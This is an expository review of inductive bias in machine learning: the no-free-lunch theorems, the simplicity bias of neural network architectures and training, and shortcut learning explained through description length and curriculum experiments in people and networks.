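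Goldblum and colleagues argue that useful designs have short descriptions. Their example is a nearly state-of-the-art vision network whose design fits into 280 characters of PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. But the description is short partly because other people had already built a short command for convolution into PyTorch. A network's architecture also acts as a language for the functions it can learn, as the next section explains.

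### Why every learner averages 50%

If no language is privileged, one could judge a learner by its average accuracy over all possible rules, weighting them equally. Every learner then scores 50%, according to the no-free-lunch theorem from the first section, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. The red-square case is small enough to check in full. However the learner reasons, it must choose one of the four possible labellings of the two unseen inputs, the red square and the blue circle. Each pair of letters in the table gives the red square's label, then the blue circle's.

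| True labels | Learner answers A, B (by colour) | Learner answers B, A (by shape) | Learner answers B, B | Learner answers A, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| B, A | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| B, B | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| A, A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The result holds for any number of inputs. Whatever the training data, half of the labellings that fit them give A to an unseen input and half give B, so either answer is right for half of them. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, which selects the method that did best on data held back from training, would then be no more justified than selecting the method that did worst.

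Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject this conclusion because giving every labelling the same weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. After a million examples, the next label is still as likely to be A as B. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers other weights has to justify them, and that as many sets of weights favour one learner as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this count gives equal weight to every set of weights, which Wolpert has not justified either. They do accept a weaker theorem that needs no weights. Any fixed procedure for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. In the table, if the true rule is shape, the colour learner gets everything wrong and the shape learner gets everything right. The theorem rules out a universal learner,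 but there may still be very widely useful ones.

### Guarantees relative to a model

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, many standard methods take a model as input as well as the data, so they are not fixed procedures of this kind. The user chooses the model, which is a set of candidate rules or a prior. One such method picks the candidate with the fewest training errors. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 independent examples, its expected error rate is at most about 1.9 percentage points above that of the best candidate, whatever the source of the data. A method that picks the candidate with the most training errors has an expected error rate within the same margin of the worst candidate's. Anyone who has reason to believe that the set contains a good rule therefore has reason to use the first method.

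This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. If the labels of a very large number of inputs were random, then in almost any set of 1,000 candidates, every candidate would be wrong about half the time. The guarantee would still be true, but it would be useless because the best candidate would do little better than the worst.

A guarantee of this kind does not justify the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that they need not all share one, such as the uniformity of nature. They find it implausible that users of machine learning rely on a general belief that the world is easy to learn. In each application, people have particular reasons for their model, and those reasons rest on earlier inferences that also need reasons. In the red square example, a learner given only rules about shape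 gets the right answer, but the teacher has then provided the structure. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that deep learning fits their account less well, because it is hard to separate the method from the model.

### Do real data favour one bias?

Goldblum and colleagues make a more general claim, that a single bias suits most of the data people actually have. Their argument starts from the fact that there are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits, but 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Fewer than one string in 2^(k−1) can therefore be shortened by k bits or more. For 20 bits, that is fewer than one string in 500,000. An average over all possible labellings is thus almost entirely an average over labellings with no pattern to find.

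To show that real labels are different, they used trained networks as compressors. A network gives a probability to each possible label, and a standard coding method can then store the correct label in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is its probability. A label with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, while storing one of ten categories directly takes 3.3 bits. For two collections of photographs and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the total was well below what direct storage would take, even including the bits needed to describe the network.

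The choice of language matters much less here than it did for the red square. Storing the CIFAR-10 training labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. If a program saves 50,000 of these, then switching to a language with a 5,000-bit interpreter still leaves a saving of at least 45,000. Only a language with much of the dataset written into it could change whether the labels count as compressible. The invariance theorem is therefore useful for the claim that large real datasets are compressible, although it could not establish which of two short rules is simpler.

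Networks also have to prefer compressible patterns. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. The formulas used only addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i, so (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i goes up from 0. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest such formula for it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and larger versions of the model assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences. This is evidence of a simplicity bias as measured in one sensible language, which the researchers chose. For the tabular data rearranged as images, the networks' actual error rates were close to the Occam bound, which is the training error plus an allowance that depends on compressed size and the number of examples. That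 is better evidence that the bias is useful outside the domain the networks were designed for.

Goldblum and colleagues also built a single learner for small and large image collections. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, did better on the small collections, and a larger transformer did better on a large one. They added the two networks' outputs together, with a penalty on the weight given to the transformer, and the combination did well on both. So a designer need not always choose a new model for each amount of data. But they acknowledge that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, so it cannot carry out many of the short algorithms that would generalise well.

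All this supports a general simplicity bias as a starting point for learning from real data, but it does not show that the shortest rule is the one people want. The paint manufacturer and the geometry teacher from the first section could each label a large and varied collection of painted shapes, one by colour and the other by shape. Both sets of labels would compress very well, and both would support Goldblum and colleagues' view of real data. If they supplied only red circles and blue squares, a learner that received pixels and preferred short programs in an ordinary programming language would probably label a red square by colour, as the manufacturer wants. To get it labelled by shape, the teacher would have to add some red squares to the examples or find a learner whose language makes the shape rule shorter.

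## Do neural networks prefer simple functions, and why?

A neural network's architecture provides a description language, even though no designer writes one down. Researchers can measure which functions have short descriptions in that language by giving a network random weights, recording which function it computes, and repeating this many times.

### From weights to functions

A network's architecture specifies how many units it has, how they connect, and what formula each unit applies to its inputs. For a given architecture, each setting of the weights produces one function, but many settings can produce the same function. Researchers call this correspondence the weight-to-function map, or the parameter-function map. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that an untrained network with random weights computes the function f.

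A single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, is small enough to analyse exactly. It outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is an adjustable constant. There are sixteen ways to assign yes or no to the four possible inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from the standard bell curve, the unit outputs yes for every input 28% of the time and no for every input another 28%, since b often outweighs the weights' contribution. "Yes only if both inputs are 1" requires a negative b that neither weight can overcome alone but both can overcome together, which happens 1.5% of the time. No setting of a single unit produces "yes if exactly one input is 1". The two functions that ignore their inputs therefore account for more than half of the probability, although the set-up includes no explicit preference for simplicity.

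Random weights play the same role here as random programs do in Solomonoff's predictor. The map from weights to functions defines a code, which depends on the architecture. By the coding result from the previous section, a function f with prior probability P(f) has a description of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits in this code. In the single unit's code, "always no" takes about 2 bits and "yes only if both inputs are 1" takes about 6.

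### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran the experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven inputs (each 0 or 1), two layers of 40 units, and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The researchers trained the network on each of 1,000 functions picked at random, and it reproduced every one perfectly, which suggests it can compute nearly all of them.

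They then drew 100 million random settings of the weights. Some functions came up again and again, although the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in 10²² if all functions were equally likely.

The frequent functions were simple. A function of seven inputs amounts to a string of 128 bits, one answer for each combination, and the researchers measured its complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads along a string and counts the new patterns it meets. Probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave the same trend. The results fit the bound

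P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where the sign ≲ means "at most, approximately". K(f) is the compression-based estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The constant a determines how quickly the ceiling on probability falls as complexity rises, and b moves the whole ceiling up or down. (This b has nothing to do with the constant in the single unit.) Both depend on the map and on the compression method, but not on f. For this network a was about 0.38 and b about 0. A function of complexity 20 could therefore have a probability of about 0.5% at most, and one of complexity 100 about four in a trillion.

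The bound is a practical version of a theorem by Solomonoff and Leonid Levin. Someone who knows the map can rank all functions by probability. At most 1,000 functions can have a probability of one in a thousand or more, so about ten bits are enough to specify the rank of any of them. A probable function can therefore be described by the map plus a few bits for its rank, so it can be complex only if the map is complex. An architecture with a complicated rule wired into it would be such a map. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the practical version, which replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, is not yet fully rigorous.

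The theorem gives only an upper bound on each function's probability. A map that made all 2¹²⁸ functions equally likely would also satisfy it, so the evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from the sampling.

To see whether this helps with learning, the researchers trained the network on 64 of the 128 input combinations, labelled by a target function, and tested it on the other 64. They compared it with an unbiased learner, which picks at random from all functions that fit the training data. When the target was simple, the network found much simpler functions than the unbiased learner and made far fewer errors. Its advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and disappeared when the target was close to the maximum complexity.

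### Weakening the bias

These results do not prove that the simplicity bias causes the good generalisation, because some other property of the network might be responsible. A better test would change only the bias. Chris Mingard, Henry Rees and colleagues found a way to do this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (final version published in 2025).

Each unit in a network passes the weighted sum of its inputs through an activation function. Mingard and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The behaviour of a deep tanh network depends on σw, the standard deviation of its random weights. When σw is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. A large σw puts it in a chaotic regime, where small differences grow and similar inputs often produce different outputs.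 Raising σw from 1 to 8 therefore weakens the simplicity bias without changing the architecture.

Even at σw = 8, the researchers estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The random networks still mostly computed complex functions, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel out, and a random network is equally likely to have any level of complexity. The distribution measured at σw = 1 was close to this, almost flat across levels of complexity. If the probability instead falls a little more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), where K is the complexity in bits, then a level of complexity 100 bits higher is about 1,000 times as likely.

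Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias made many more errors on the other 64. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, while the strongly biased network typically learned a simpler one. The difference in errors shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both networks did badly. The unbiased learner did no better than chance, because 2⁶⁴ functions fit any 64 training labels.

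In another experiment, they discarded every learned function whose complexity was above a chosen cap. All the learners did best when the cap equalled the complexity of the target. Raising the cap further made the unbiased learner steadily worse, as classical theory predicts for a growing class of functions, but hardly affected the network with σw = 1. A strong enough bias can therefore replace a limit on capacity, and the designer does not need to know the right limit beforehand.

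They also tried to calculate what trained networks would learn. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a function f after the training set S is

P(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S).

The likelihood P(S|f) is 1 if f gets every training label right and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that get every label right. Conditioning on the data therefore rules out the functions that get any label wrong and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. As in the Occam bound for perfect fits, a function with error rate ε gets all m examples right with probability about (1 − ε)^m, which is about 1 in 850 for a 10% error rate and 64 examples.

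For each level of complexity, the researchers multiplied the probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity by the average chance of survival of the five most accurate functions at that level. The second quantity depends on the target but not on the network. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that 1,000 trained networks learned, for both values of σw, three targets and several sizes of training set. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference. The calculation predicts how complex the learned function will be without identifying it, and it requires knowing the target. It therefore explains what training does, but an engineer could not use it to forecast performance on an unsolved problem.

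The same pattern appeared with 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Raising σw or adding layers to tanh networks increased the error on new images. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the stronger bias shrank. They could not calculate the likelihood for images, so this evidence depends on its similarity to the smaller case. Mingard and colleagues say their account explains why large networks generalise at all, but not why one good network does better than another.

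### Which parts of a network matter?

*Neural Redshift*, by Damien Teney and colleagues, extends the study of random weights to more kinds of network. Most of its networks took two numbers as input, so the researchers could draw the function each one computed as a grey-scale picture. They measured complexity by the frequencies in the picture, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by how well it compressed. The three measures largely agreed. The table gives the main findings.

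| Component | What it does | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero | Keeps it low at any depth or weight size |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | Bends a unit's output into an S-shape, a wave or a bump | Makes it rise steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | Lower it |
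| Layer normalisation | Rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard average and spread | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Gating | Multiplies one internal signal by another | Raises it |
| More units per layer | Increases the range of functions the network can represent | None |

Weight size matters less with ReLU because doubling all the weights and constants in a layer only doubles its output. With tanh, larger weights turn a gentle slope into a nearly sudden step. This explains why Mingard and colleagues could vary the bias towards simple functions by changing σw in tanh networks, and why the same change hardly affected their ReLU networks.

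The researchers also designed an architecture with no preference among frequencies. It adds up waves of every frequency, and with random weights its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but it is practically useless on new cases. So training does not automatically give a network a useful bias when its architecture lacks one.

A strong preference for simplicity can also be a handicap. In one task the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the label changes more often as the sum increases, so the function to be learned is more complex. ReLU networks solved only the version with the divisor 10. On the others they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new lists. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three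 versions after the researchers adjusted a constant that multiplies the input to each activation function. The best value of this constant was larger for smaller divisors. But some activation functions failed at any setting, so matching the complexity of the target is not sufficient.

In their 2025 paper, Teney and colleagues learned activation functions instead of choosing them by hand. They represented each function as straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the current activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on data held back from training. Each round used fresh starting weights and a different split of the data, so that the learned function would also work in later networks.

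In image classification, a search for better activation functions that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use, and accuracy barely improved. The researchers then used the same images but had the networks output the category number as a quantity, so a picture of a seven required an output near 7. On this task, the learned activation functions did clearly better than ReLU, and the networks computed more complex functions. The best bias therefore depended on the form of the answer as well as the subject matter.

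They also tested 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds, but networks with learned activation functions matched the trees. Simple functions worked better on some datasets and complex ones on others.

### What does gradient descent add?

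Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces training error fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples for each step. Many researchers have attributed good generalisation to this procedure rather than to the architecture.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by several of the same researchers as the Mingard study, compares the probability that SGD ends at a particular function that fits the training data with the probability that random weights compute that function, given that they fit the data. The two probabilities correlated strongly across a range of architectures and datasets. The researchers concluded that large networks generalise mainly because of the weight-to-function map, rather than a special property of SGD.

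Linear regression shows how training and random sampling can favour the same solutions. Suppose the only training example has the features 1 and 2 and the target 5, so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it. Each step of gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 2, because those are the example's features. Starting from (0, 0), it arrives at (1, 2), the low-norm solution described in the first section. The squares of these weights add up to 5, whereas those of (5, 0), which fits equally well, add up to 25. Starting from (2, −1), gradient descent arrives at (3, 1), because the part of the starting weights that does not affect the prediction never changes. If the starting weights are drawn from a standard bell curve, the final weights have the same distribution as random weights drawn from the same curve that happen to fit the example. Deep networks are not linear in their weights,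 and for them the agreement between training and random sampling is an experimental finding.

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random instead of using gradients. They found that weights that happened to fit the training data well also tended to do well on new data, about as often as weights found by gradient descent. *Neural Redshift* reports that this result holds with a different measure of training error but not with the architecture that has no preference among frequencies. In a further test, gradient descent began from weights that made a simplicity-biased network compute a complex function. The trained network no longer computed a complex function, which suggests that the simplicity of trained networks doesn't come only from a simple starting point.

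The optimiser affects the order in which a network learns. A network fits the slow variations in its data before the rapid ones, a pattern called spectral bias. *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one form of simplicity bias. In very wide networks, the training error splits into components that shrink at different rates. If a smooth component shrinks by 10% at each step and a rapid one by 0.1%, then after 50 steps only 0.5% of the first error remains, but 95% of the second. A network that stops training at this point has learned most of the smooth component but little of the rapid one. The rates also depend on the architecture, so spectral bias does not come from gradient descent alone.

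Training also finds complex functions faster than random guessing would. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the number of training steps grew almost in proportion to the complexity of the target function. With random guessing, the number would have grown exponentially, putting complex functions out of reach in practice.

The optimiser's bias is not always reliable. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Cohen, 2024) studies networks that process a sequence by updating a running internal state. When a small model of this kind supplies the labels, gradient descent leads a larger one to generalise well from many training sets. But adding certain correctly labelled examples makes generalisation fail, which the paper proves and also demonstrates in experiments. A bias that depends so much on which correct examples are present cannot be a general preference for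 the simplest rule.

The evidence that the architecture causes the preference for simplicity is strongest for small networks, where researchers can sample functions directly. Mingard and colleagues think SGD probably helps networks learn useful internal features, and that much of the progress in large systems such as GPT-4 comes from biases the optimiser introduces. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) also argue in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that both architecture and optimisation contribute to grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

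### Transformers and sensitivity

Transformers also have a simplicity bias before training. *Neural Redshift* tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with random weights. Given one random token (a word or piece of a word), the model produced 100 more, and the researchers measured the sequence's simplicity by how well it compressed. On average, the 1,000 sequences they tested were fairly simple. Replacing GPT-2's usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex, as in the smaller networks.

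Many studies of transformers measure complexity by sensitivity. For a function whose inputs are each 0 or 1, average sensitivity is the number of inputs that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all combinations of input values. With seven inputs, a function that copies the first input has an average sensitivity of 1. The majority function, which gives the more common of the seven values, has about 2.2. Parity, which reports whether the number of 1s is odd, has 7, the maximum, because every flip changes the answer. Yet a very short program can compute parity, so low sensitivity is different from a short description.

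*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. With random weights, transformers were more strongly biased towards low-sensitivity functions than recurrent networks were. Vasudeva and colleagues used artificial data to separate a preference for low sensitivity from a preference for functions that depend on only a few tokens. Transformers learned the low-sensitivity function even when it depended on many tokens.

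Average sensitivity may not be the best measure of simplicity for language models. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that it does not extend naturally to real-valued inputs or explain why the outputs of large language models depend mostly on a few inputs. They propose measuring how well an output withstands noise in all inputs at once. Rewarding this stability sped up training by about 35% on algorithmic tasks and 75% on next-token prediction.

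The preference for simple functions can help or harm learning when the inputs contain errors. Peters, Zambianco and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on inputs with random errors and tested them on clean ones. The transformers learned the correct rule for some parity and majority functions that depend on only a few inputs, while a type of recurrent network failed on these functions even with modest noise. The transformers failed on other functions, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity bias.

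Attention, which gives transformers much of their flexibility, introduces its own bias. For each position in a sequence, the network scores how relevant the other positions are and combines their contents according to the scores. Linear attention weights each position in proportion to its score. Softmax attention, the standard form, uses the exponential of the score instead, so high scores count for much more. Pari, Duggal and colleagues (2026) found in *Simplicity Bias in Attention* that linear attention was better at inferring a numerical relationship from examples in its input, while softmax was better at looking up a particular item.

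They then used a polynomial with adjustable coefficients to convert scores to weights. Such polynomials include linear attention and can approximate softmax. When training started from linear attention, the polynomial came close to the better of the two fixed forms on each task. On the numerical task, it also did better than the same polynomial started from an approximation of softmax, although both could represent the same functions. The starting point therefore mattered here, unlike in the test in *Neural Redshift*. This may be because the coefficients shape the attention function, which acts much like an activation function, so setting their starting values is partly a choice of architecture.

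### How much structure does the bias contain?

Designers can therefore adjust the simplicity bias, and they sometimes do so without intending to. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, examine models that forecast quantities measured over time, such as electricity use. One of them, Chronos-Bolt, groups 16 successive measurements into a patch before processing them, which makes it favour slow variations. In a test on the sum of a slow and a fast wave, it largely missed the fast one, while a version with patches of one measurement captured it much better. Chronos-Bolt was meant to improve on an earlier model, Chronos, and its design choices worked well on standard tests. But Chronos made better forecasts for chaotic systems, where rapid variations carry essential information.

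Teney and colleagues argue that researchers arrived at default activations such as ReLU by trial and error, largely on vision tasks. A network described as general-purpose therefore contains some information about which kinds of function worked well on images.

A learned activation function is a weak form of built-in structure, less specific than convolution and much less specific than a tree for processing sentences. About 50 numbers describe it, and every unit in the network can share it. It can also be useful well beyond one task. Teney and colleagues compared networks on 22 algorithmic tasks, using a score based on accuracy and speed of learning. An activation function learned from all the tasks together averaged 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Functions learned from a single task still averaged 54.0% across the whole set.

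Such a setting can make a network more likely to learn the intended rule, but someone has to know which way to adjust it. Teney and colleagues made images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph, with both halves predicting the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit alone. The researchers found an activation function that shifted the networks towards the photograph, but they searched for it using additional images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Those images provided the same kind of information that a few labelled red squares would give a learner directly.

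## When is the simplest rule a shortcut?

The preference for simple functions described in the previous section prevents overfitting, but it can also lead a network to a shortcut when a simple feature of the training data happens to predict the labels. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. If it looked only at colour, it would be right about nearly every picture but wrong about polar bears. If it used the animal's shape, it would make fewer mistakes but need a more complicated rule.

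### Ignoring the harder feature

Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the two classes. Suppose the feature is a single number. One cut separates the classes if one contains the negative numbers and the other the positive numbers, but it takes four cuts if the classes alternate in five bands along the number line.

In one dataset, each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to label every example correctly. Labelling by the first feature took one cut, while each of the other 49 took four. In an image version, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, like the pictures at the end of the previous section. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck.

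To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, so that those features no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing, while shuffling all the others made no difference. The networks had learned nothing usable from the complex features, and they remained confident even when those features contradicted the simple one.

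Shah and colleagues proved this for a small network and a reduced version of the data. That version had one feature that needed a single cut, one with three bands, and many that were pure noise. With high probability, gradient descent gives the simple feature much larger weights than the banded one, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of inputs. The trained network also has a very low error rate on new cases from the same source.

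In a further experiment, the simple feature was less reliable. For a tenth of the examples, its value came from an ambiguous range between the two classes, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. The banded features still predicted every label, but the networks continued to rely on the simple one, so the bias reduced accuracy even on familiar cases. Two common remedies failed on these datasets: combining several separately trained networks, and adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes.

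### What a rule costs

The number of cuts ranks features by complexity, but it doesn't measure how unreliable a simple feature must be before a learner abandons it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) answer this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* using the minimum description length principle. It takes L(p) bits to state a rule p, and additional bits to encode the labels of N pictures using that rule. The better the rule predicts the labels, the fewer additional bits are needed.

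If the labels are partly random, some of the cost of encoding them is unavoidable and is the same for every rule. Leaving it out, the learner chooses the rule that minimises

L(p) + N·KL(p).

KL(p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed per label when using the rule instead of the true probabilities. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the number of examples, so the rule with the lowest total can change as more examples are added.

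Suppose a system must sort photographs into water birds and land birds. The shortcut is to look for water in the background. The robust rule uses the bird's own features, such as its feet and feathers, which predict the label in any location. An environment-specific rule identifies which collection a photograph came from and uses every coincidence in that collection. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

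| Rule | Bits for the rule | Excess bits per label | Total, 1,000 examples | Total, 10,000 examples | Total, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 50 | 0.30 | 350 | 3,050 | 30,050 |
| Robust | 500 | 0.05 | 550 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Environment-specific | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The totals for the shortcut and the robust rule are equal when 50 + 0.30N = 500 + 0.05N, which gives N = 1,800. The totals for the robust rule and the environment-specific rule are equal when 500 + 0.05N = 3,000, which gives N = 50,000. The learner therefore uses the robust rule when it has between 1,800 and 50,000 examples.

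More data help at first because the shortcut's mistakes add up. The robust rule takes 450 more bits to state than the shortcut but saves 0.25 bits on every label, so it makes up the difference after 1,800 labels. The environment-specific rule takes 2,500 more bits to state than the robust rule and saves only 0.05 bits per label, so it makes up the difference after 50,000 labels. It is the most accurate of the three on new photographs from the same collections, but it can fail on photographs from elsewhere. In-distribution accuracy therefore keeps rising as the learner moves from rule to rule, while out-of-distribution accuracy rises and then falls.

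There may be no amount of data for which the robust rule needs the fewest total bits. If the shortcut needed only 0.055 excess bits per label, its total would stay below the robust rule's up to 90,000 examples. But the environment-specific rule's total would fall below the shortcut's at about 53,600, so the learner would go directly from one unreliable rule to the other. If the shortcut fits the training data as well as the robust rule does, the second term is the same for both, and the shorter rule has the lower total however large N is. This is true of the red square and of the datasets in which every feature predicted the label perfectly.

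### Predicting when networks switch

To test the account on real networks, Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) with prequential coding. In this method, a sender and a receiver both have the pictures, and they start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's probabilities. Both then train their networks on that label, the sender uses the updated network to encode the second label, and so on. By the end, the receiver can train the final network without being sent its weights.

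Early labels take more bits to encode because the network has not yet learned the rule. The estimate of L(p), the rule's length, is the total number of extra bits these labels take compared with encoding them using the final network. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the first 100 labels takes 1 bit and every later one takes 0.1. Each of the first 100 labels then takes 0.9 extra bits, so the rule's length is 90 bits. A rule that took 1,000 labels to learn, with the same number of bits per label, would have a length of 900 bits. In practice, the researchers retrained the network only at selected dataset sizes because retraining after every label would take too long.

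In the test, a network had to tell from a picture whether a handwritten digit was 5 or greater. The digit's shape was the robust feature. Each digit was red or green, and the pictures came from two environments. In one, green went with the "smaller" label and red with "greater", and in the other the colours were reversed. In some experiments, the rightmost column of pixels contained a watermark, a pattern taken from a set belonging to the picture's environment. A network that memorised the patterns could identify the environment and then read the label from the colour.

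In the first scenario there was no useful watermark, and three-quarters of the pictures came from one environment. Colour therefore predicted the label 75% of the time, leaving about 0.81 excess bits per label. Shape predicted it perfectly. Networks relied on colour when trained on few pictures and on shape when trained on more.

In the second scenario the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also reversed 15% of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape could be right only 85% of the time, leaving about 0.61 excess bits per label. They assigned the colours to fit the labels after these reversals, so a network that used both watermark and colour could predict every label, including the wrong ones, but it had to memorise 100 patterns to do so. Networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data and on the watermark when trained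 on a lot.

Marty and colleagues repeated this with different amounts of noise and different numbers of patterns. For each version, they calculated the dataset size at which the equation predicts a change of rule. To find where trained networks actually switched, they shuffled each feature and checked which shuffle reduced accuracy more. The correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. As the equation implies, networks switched to shape with less data when the colours were noisier, and kept using shape up to larger dataset sizes when there were more watermark patterns.

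This is strong evidence for the trade-off in a small setting. The networks had only two hidden layers, and each picture had only three features of interest. Near the switching point, networks used a mixture of features, whereas the equation predicts a sudden change. L(p) here measures how quickly a particular kind of network learns a rule, which depends on the assumptions built into that network. The experiment therefore shows that learning speed and predictive power together forecast which feature a network will use, but not that networks prefer rules with short programs in some neutral language.

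Shah and colleagues' result with an unreliable simple feature is harder to explain this way. That feature gave no information about a tenth of the examples, so relying on it required 0.1 extra bits per label. With enough data, a learner that minimised the total number of bits would have abandoned it. Either those networks needed a very large number of bits to learn the banded features, or training left the networks with a rule that no longer minimised the total.

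### Simple rules that persist

An experiment from November 2026 gives evidence that learners can get stuck in this way. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in body pattern, antennae and wings. Sorting by one of these features gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for two. Participants had 240 trials with feedback after each, then a test without feedback.

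Unlike in the red-square problem, the training data in this task rule out the simple rule, because they include two exceptions that contradict it. Many people adopted the rule anyway. When the bugs came in random order, 47.6% of participants were following it by the third of five blocks, compared with 25.4% who had also learned the exceptions. In the first block, people were right about the exceptions only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if they were applying the rule to every bug.

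The researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's exact sequence of trials, and the networks behaved similarly. A network's accuracy on the bugs that followed the rule typically passed 60% after 48 trials, while its accuracy on the exceptions took 144 trials to reach that level.

A preference for short descriptions can't explain this delay unless the exceptions take many bits to describe in the learner's own code. Listing the labels of all eight bugs takes 8 bits. The simple rule is wrong on a quarter of trials, so correcting its errors takes about 0.81 bits per trial, and within ten trials the corrections take more bits than the list. Rubruck and colleagues offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. A network that starts with small weights first learns the feature that accounts for most of the variation in the labels. Its internal representation of the bugs then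 shrinks to little more than that feature. The other features produce almost no activity inside the network, so the training signal that would restore them is weak.

The order of the examples can counteract this. One group of participants saw only rule-following bugs in the first block, and then the share of exceptions rose steadily to half. Another group had the reverse order. Every group saw each bug equally often overall.

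| Order of examples | People who used the rule and its exceptions at test | Networks that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then exceptions | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Random | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions first, then rule | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The first group had seen the exceptions most recently, which alone might explain why they did better. To test this in the networks, the researchers added a final block with the same mixture of bugs for every group. About two-thirds of the advantage on the exceptions remained, but the harm from the reverse order disappeared.

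If curricula work by restoring neglected features, they should help more when a learner has neglected more features. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first practised on different bugs. Some learned a rule about one feature, and others a rule about a combination of two, such as round wings with a heart-patterned body or double wings with stripes. Everyone then did the original task. The gradual order raised the share who mastered the exceptions by the end of training from 41.7% to 78.8% among people who had practised the one-feature rule, and from 51.4% to 73.4% among those who had practised the two-feature rule.

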